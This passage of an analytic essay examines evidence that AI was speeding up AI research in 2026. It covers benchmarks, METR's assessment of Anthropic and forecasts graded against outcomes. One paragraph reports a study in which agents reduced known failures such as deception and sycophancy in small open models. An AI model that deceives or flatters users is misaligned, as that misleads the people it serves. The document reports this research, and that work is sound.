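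Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each of the eight problems with the same coding agent and limits, after several paid hours of background reading. The best attempt on each problem became the human baseline. A model's efficiency is the computing time the expert needed divided by the time the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the model is twice as efficient.

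Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Humans had therefore lost their advantage on long budgets for problems like these, at least against the best model. The interval for Claude Fable 5.1 included 1, so it may have been no better than the best experts.

The leading models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. But their final scores, regardless of how quickly they reached them, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. At the recent rates, nine months would bring an eightfold gain in efficiency and a 1.5-fold gain in final scores.

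A model can be much more efficient than an expert but finish with only a slightly better result, because progress slows as the easy improvements run out. Suppose an expert scores 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40, while a model scores 1.0 after 20 hours and 1.05 after 40. The model is twice as efficient because it reaches 1.0 in half the time, but its final score is only 5% higher. The efficiency figure is more relevant to a company that mainly wants ordinary improvements sooner, while the final score is more relevant to one that needs better ideas than its researchers would have had.

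TasteVal still provides a clear score and fast feedback after every experiment. TASTE, a separate benchmark with a similar name, gives no such feedback. Anthropic built it from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model has to guess which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's labels 77% of the time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that the best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time. When Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

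With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model's 60% was barely distinguishable from guessing. The newer models may be no worse than the older ones, but there is no sign that they improved. The human labels are also imperfect, because the researchers agreed more often than chance only after discussing the proposals, which the models could not do. TASTE measures agreement with experts, so a model loses points if it correctly prefers an unpopular idea. Nobody has run all the proposed projects to find out which would have succeeded.

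Another Anthropic study shows how much agents can do once people have defined success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten known problems in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents had to come up with methods as well as write code, but people had already identified the failures and found ways to measure them. An unknown failure in a much larger model would be a harder test of whether agents can do this research alone.

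### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is more direct evidence than any of these benchmarks. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. They saw test scores for unreleased models but did not try the models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

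METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up applies only to well-specified tasks and is relative to the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. Most, but not all, of the team supported the estimate, and METR said it would not have been surprised by a speed-up closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. As with Epoch's own index, the distances between models depend on the assumed curve. Other assumptions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit about as well. If Anthropic had an unusually slow period before late 2025, the later speed-up would also look larger than it was.

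Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

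METR relied on more than the index, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other companies speed up. Outsiders can therefore examine the 1.9 figure but not METR's main reasons for believing that progress had roughly doubled. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work.

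METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, a subjective estimate that it considered very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought factors other than AI had mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said AI made it practical to run experiments that people used to skip because each took a day or two to program, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

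Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that this might change soon. With AI's help, research had apparently sped up a great deal while people still directed the most important work.

The exact size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress. In its public August report, the company said it had not reached a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already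 crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra thinks the October figures show that Anthropic has passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Because these estimates are so uncertain, a company could be well past a factor of two before anyone could prove it.

### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic has published several measures of how much of its work AI does, and all have risen quickly. The latest code figures come from an October 2026 securities filing covered by Infobae. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the share of research that Claude leads.

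| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by Claude | More than 80% (reported in June 2026) | More than 90% (September 2026) |
| Code per engineer | 8 times the 2021–2024 level (second quarter of 2026) | More than 45 times the 2024 level (third quarter) |
| Success on the hardest, least-specified coding tasks | About 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Share of AI research and development led by Claude | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

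The figures for writing code and leading research differ so much because an engineer can decide what to build, have Claude write all of it, and review the result. The 26% figure comes closer to measuring autonomy, but it is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. No outside group has checked whether human experts would give similar ratings.

The amount of code is a poor measure of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the real gain from the same figure. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on code and now produce M times as much of it, a standard economic model gives

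gain in research output per person = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the gain is about 2.8 times. Kwa estimates about 2.5 times, because AI code may be wordier and some of it may have little value. The model assumes that AI helps only with code, so the estimate is too low if AI also helps people plan or interpret experiments. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with these assumptions.

Cotra instead worked backwards from METR's finding and got a much larger number. AI progress comes from training models with more computing power and from better algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and the contribution from computing stays the same, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

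Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of researchers' speed, so they must work nine times as fast to triple it through faster work alone. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's figure, Cotra estimates the required speed-up at four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. A tenfold speed-up means researchers do everything ten times as fast, completing ten days' work in one. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own average speed-up at about 12 times. This is close to Cotra's estimate but is weak evidence, given how wrong the programmers in METR's 2025 trial were about their own speed.

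Computing power could explain part of the gap between Kwa's estimate and Cotra's. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used to train models, which is a different quantity. Tadepalli uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group:

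software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If labour and experiment compute both double, progress doubles. Doubling labour alone would make it only 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55), so Tadepalli concludes that AI's help accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's 80%. Tadepalli infers what Anthropic did from what it had reason to do, not from a public record. A breakdown of Anthropic's spending on experiments over time would help settle the question.

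### Whether the slow parts hold back the rest

Even very capable agents may not speed up research much if some of the work stays slow. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days now needs 8 days for the first part and 20 for the second. It takes 28 days in total, so the whole project runs about 3.6 times as fast. If AI did the first part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, and the gain could never exceed fivefold. In general, if AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s,

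overall gain = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

The usual reply is that the share AI can't speed up is also shrinking. The table shows how much this matters.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall gain if that work is 10 times as fast | Overall gain if it is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times |

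With 80% of the work automated, making that part another ten times as fast adds little, whereas extending AI's help to more of the work adds a lot. The remaining fifth now takes 20 of the 28 days, so the company has a strong reason to automate it next. The rise in the share of research led by Claude suggests that this slow part is shrinking, and TasteVal suggests that choosing experiments need not remain a human job. But the last few percent may be much harder to automate than the rest, and the poor results on TASTE concern the kind of judgment that would be left.

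The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same mixture of work, but Anthropic's researchers began running experiments they used to skip. Kwa shows that the growth in code rules out the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If half of researchers' time used to go into code, their code output could at most double under such a bottleneck, however fast AI wrote it, but it rose eightfold. This argument is weaker if much of the extra code contributed little to research.

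Limited computing power is harder to overcome, since an agent can design an experiment in minutes and then wait days for it to run. In Greenblatt's formula, researchers who work ten times as fast with the same computing power make progress only about 3.5 times as fast. They would have to work about 66 times as fast to make progress ten times as fast.

Better experiments can partly replace computing power, which is why TasteVal measures efficiency. If Opus 5.5's 2.3-fold advantage carried over to a company's real research, it would be as useful as 2.3 times the computing power for experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, that alone would speed up progress by about 45%. The advantage may not carry over, because TasteVal's experiments fit on one chip, while real experiments often need more.

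Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's finding is strong evidence against the view that computing power holds research back regardless of labour. Progress roughly doubled, and Davidson attributes this mainly to faster labour. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute grew too, the finding is weaker evidence. Davidson also finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power will slow progress later, especially if some of the best algorithms outperform others only in very large models. Small experiments would not reveal those algorithms, however well agents chose the experiments.

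Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score because METR had seen data from real research. But Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so other researchers can't check whether METR gave enough weight to computing power or to the judgments that agents still make badly.

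## What each camp predicted and what happened

Both camps can explain the 2026 results in hindsight, but their supporters' earlier predictions are a harder test. A prediction from either camp counts if it has a date and names a number or event that an outsider can check. Errors in time-horizon forecasts are easiest to compare in doublings. If the actual time horizon is 20 hours, a forecast of 10 hours was one doubling too low and a forecast of 40 hours was one doubling too high.

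### Forecasts of the time horizon

The latest time horizon estimate comes from METR's November 2026 update. Faisal gives it as about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, for models such as GPT-6 Astra. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues found, it would reach about 52 hours by the end of December. The comparisons below use 40 hours because the 52-hour figure is calculated rather than measured.

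Horizons grew much faster than METR's original trend, which had them doubling every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025. At that pace, horizons would have doubled three times over the next 21 months, to eight hours, which is a fifth of the real figure. METR had also noted in 2025 that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. A four-month doubling time gives 38 hours, almost exactly right. But the evidence for the faster pace came from only six models, so it was reasonable at the time to trust the six-year record more.

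Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that AGI before 2029 now seemed substantially less likely. He put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. But he added that o3 might have caused a single jump, with progress since then closer to the old average. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours. Models had passed eight hours about half a year later than in the fast scenario, and if progress had slowed to the old pace, the slowdown hadn't lasted.

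Late in 2025, when METR's longest published horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, about a dozen of its staff answered an informal poll. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. METR's November figure was above 32 hours.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The poll scores (1 − 0.68)² = 0.10 on the first question and (1 − 0.29)² = 0.50 on the second, an average of 0.30. Two closely related questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but the low forecast on the second is notable because the person who ran the poll thought the respondents probably expected faster progress than METR's staff as a whole.

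The respondents also gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer, since METR might run out of long tasks. That worry was justified, because in May METR stopped trusting its old suite for estimates above 16 hours. The 32-hour question now depends entirely on the new tasks.

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have sped up. In March she judged this forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The January forecast was closer to the measured horizon of 40 hours, with a median 0.7 doublings too low, while the March guess was at least 1.3 doublings too high. However, the March guess was for tasks like those in METR's old suite, and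 the new tasks are more open-ended, which may have lowered the measured horizon.

| Forecast | Predicted horizon | Measured horizon | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month trend (March 2025) | 8 hours, November 2026 | About 40 hours | 2.3 doublings too low |
| Greenblatt's fast scenario (2025) | 8 hours, August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 1.8 doublings too high |
| AI 2027 (April 2025) | 4 hours at 80% success, end of 2025 | About 42 minutes | 2.5 doublings too high |
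| METR staff poll (late 2025) | A little over 20 hours, end of 2026 | About 40 hours | Nearly 1 doubling too low |
| Cotra (January 2026) | 24 hours, end of 2026 | About 40 hours | 0.7 doublings too low |
| Cotra (March 2026) | More than 100 hours, end of 2026 | About 40 hours | At least 1.3 doublings too high |

The poll's median is a rough inference from the two probabilities, and Greenblatt described a possibility rather than his best guess. If the horizon reaches 52 hours by the end of December, the two low forecasts for that date would be 0.4 doublings further off, and the March guess would be 0.4 doublings closer. Errors of less than one doubling mean little because they are smaller than the 2.3-fold uncertainty that ErnestScribbler found in the horizons.

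In January Cotra also predicted that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be 169 at the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, and at least two newer models have since led the index, so the forecast looks close.

### AI 2027

AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, made many numerical predictions that critics could check. In August 2025, readers of *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a discussion thread on LessWrong, compared two of them with the results so far. One was that SWE-bench Verified scores would reach 85% by the end of that month. The best score had risen from about 64% when the scenario came out to about 75%, roughly half of the predicted gain.

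That miss now looks less serious. If OpenAI was right about the benchmark's faulty tests, an agent could hardly have scored above 84% through skill alone.

The scenario's other miss, on the 80% horizon, is harder to excuse. Its graph showed the horizon reaching four hours at the end of 2025, but GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and METR put one leading model of late 2025 at 42 minutes.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, later graded all of its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The 65% figure averages over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, which they considered a worse indicator. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the main estimate to about 75%.

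In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The same calculation at 75% gives roughly mid-2027 to late 2028. They expected training compute and research staff to grow more slowly, which would push the dates back, leaving aside any help from AI itself.

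That help seems to have arrived early. Mowshowitz notes that the twofold speed-up METR reported at Anthropic came several months earlier than in the scenario. But Naam found that the scenario's 80% horizons were more than 100 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Supporters and critics of AI 2027 can therefore both cite accurate figures by choosing different measures.

### How much AI would speed up research

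Mowshowitz says that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected a large acceleration either. In November, METR estimated a speedup of about twofold for Anthropic, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low, but the evidence doesn't rule it out. METR attributed roughly 80% of the extra speed to AI. If the pace of progress doubled, AI alone made it about 1.8 times as fast. If progress was only 1.3 times as fast, AI alone made it 1.24 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.3), which is inside his range. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that METR cited no decisive evidence for the cause. The estimate also covers only one company.

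Mowshowitz was less surprised, having seen an estimate of at least 1.5 times in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier. But Davidson wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than expected and was also improving faster.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on September 6 the company announced that it had met the goal. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result.

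By that loose definition, the claim is believable and the goal counts as met. METR's working-week figure fits the definition, which also allows human direction. Meeting the goal doesn't show that the system can work alone, since unassisted success was 35% on tasks of four to eight hours in OpenAI's own October data.

### Games, parties and theorems

In January Cotra also made ten predictions about specific achievements in 2026, and she scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In each of five fields, she named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance.

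| Field | 80% task | Status in August | 20% task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a practised top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
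| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably possible | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Done in spirit |

If her probabilities were right, about five of the ten should come true by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). By mid-August, two had clearly come true, or four on a generous count. She judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead.

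The score for the mathematics paper depends on how literally one reads the prediction. AI agents had proved or refuted more than a dozen open questions, with computer-checked proofs, but several people told Cotra that agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. She had mainly been thinking of the mathematics itself, so she counted the paper as done in spirit.

The sceptics' best evidence here comes from logistics tasks. Organizing a birthday party needs no advanced skill, yet Cotra could find no documented case of an agent doing it from start to finish. Two AI models that helped her with the scoring disagreed about whether an agent had done so. She was much surer that agents would fail at organizing a wedding, because she expected their weak reliability and judgment to cause serious trouble in a project of that size. She also warned that she had chosen tasks that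 were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

### What sceptics and company leaders predicted

Marcus has published more checkable predictions than most sceptics. He made 25 for 2025 in *Review of past predictions* (2025). His high-confidence predictions included no AGI that year and no single system that could solve more than four of the Marcus–Brundage tasks, a set of challenges he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct.

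Like OpenAI, he graded his own predictions, and some of the outcomes he lists, such as that agents "didn't turn out to be reliable", have no agreed threshold. His correct prediction about AGI was a good answer to Elon Musk, who had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. But it is little evidence of how fast agents were improving, because it fits slow and very rapid progress about equally well.

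In May 2026, Marcus made a more specific prediction, that Claude Mythos Preview would score below 20% on the Remote Labor Index. He was probably right, since the newer Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%. By November, however, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

Company leaders made bolder claims. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks some of the best-known. By September it had settled five of its eleven forecasts and marked four as missed. The one success was an AI gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Ledger chooses forecasts for their prominence, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

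| Prediction | Outcome | How clearly it resolves |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus: no AGI in 2025 | Correct | Fairly clearly, despite disputes over the definition |
| Marcus: no system solves more than four Marcus–Brundage tasks by the end of 2025 | Correct by his own count | Fairly clearly |
| Marcus: 2025 will be known as the peak of the AI bubble | Cannot be scored | He added that valuations might rise before they fell |
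| Altman: agents join the workforce in 2025 | AI Forecast Ledger marks it missed | Loosely, since "join" has no threshold |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic: AI writes 90% of code in 2025 | AI Forecast Ledger marks it missed | Clearly, if it means all code |
| Musk: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | AI Forecast Ledger marks it missed | Fairly clearly |

Amodei's prediction came true at Anthropic about nine months late, with Claude writing more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026. Anthropic also had strong reasons to use its own product. Altman's prediction failed more clearly. Newport argues in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that nobody produced an equivalent of Claude Code or Codex for other kinds of work that year. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu.

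Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are much harder to score. The title of their article on why AI "won't" replace software engineers is a prediction without a date, so events could prove it wrong but never right. They also predicted slow change in workplaces but gave no number. In November Newsroom America reported that Kapoor was not surprised by models' weak results on open-ended tasks. This fits what he had argued earlier, but he was reacting to the results rather than predicting them.

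The claim of a "growing chasm" between easily verified and open-ended tasks could become a testable forecast if it included two measures and a date. The closest test so far is OpenAI's data on real research tasks. On those tasks, the 50% time horizon doubled every three to five months, depending on the assumed slope, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks. The gap may therefore be growing, shrinking or staying the same.

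In *Timelines June 2025*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that large companies had not transformed their work because it is hard to get humanlike labor out of language models, rather than because managers were too cautious. Agents' failures on real work support him, but his claim can't be scored fairly without a date and a measure of humanlike labor.

### Which forecasts ran slow and which ran fast

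Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Amodei's prediction about code fits that rule if one counts only Anthropic.

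Todd had also underestimated progress. In a March 2025 article, he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He extended the trend to the end of 2026, and the numbers he gave proved too low.

This pattern holds best for mathematics and well-specified software. Predictions about agents doing whole jobs overestimated the pace of progress, as did AI 2027's prediction about 80% reliability. AI companies' revenue is an exception, because it depends on adoption but still grew faster than expected. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

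Most forecasts of fast progress in 2025 were wrong, as were most forecasts of slow progress in 2026. Forecasters who revised their views in between often overcorrected. Greenblatt became more cautious shortly before time horizons grew quickly, and Cotra raised her forecast from 24 hours to more than 100 after a single striking result.

### Forecasts that remain open

In January 2026, METR extrapolated its long-run trend to a one-month horizon (167 working hours) in 2030. Reaching that from 40 hours takes about 2.1 more doublings, which would be complete by July 2027 at the current pace, or by February 2028 at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. The horizon will therefore reach one month before 2030 unless growth nearly stops or the 40-hour figure is far too high.

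In its most ambitious forecast, now almost due, Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 to expect "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Greenblatt explained his doubts in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. Results in mathematics partly support Anthropic, but Hong found in November that no model met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Both sides may claim to have been right because there is no agreed test for "most disciplines".

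The sceptical essay *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* gives an exact date but has a similar problem of definition. It supports its prediction partly by describing progress up to OpenAI's o3-mini, an early 2025 model, as slow and incremental, a claim that can already be checked. On METR's tasks, the time horizon has grown from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to about 40 hours, more than nine doublings in under four years. The prediction could still come true, but this argument no longer holds for software.

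Two forecasts about automating AI research have deadlines in 2027 and 2028. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI published its definition and test in advance, an outside group could score that goal far more clearly than the intern goal.
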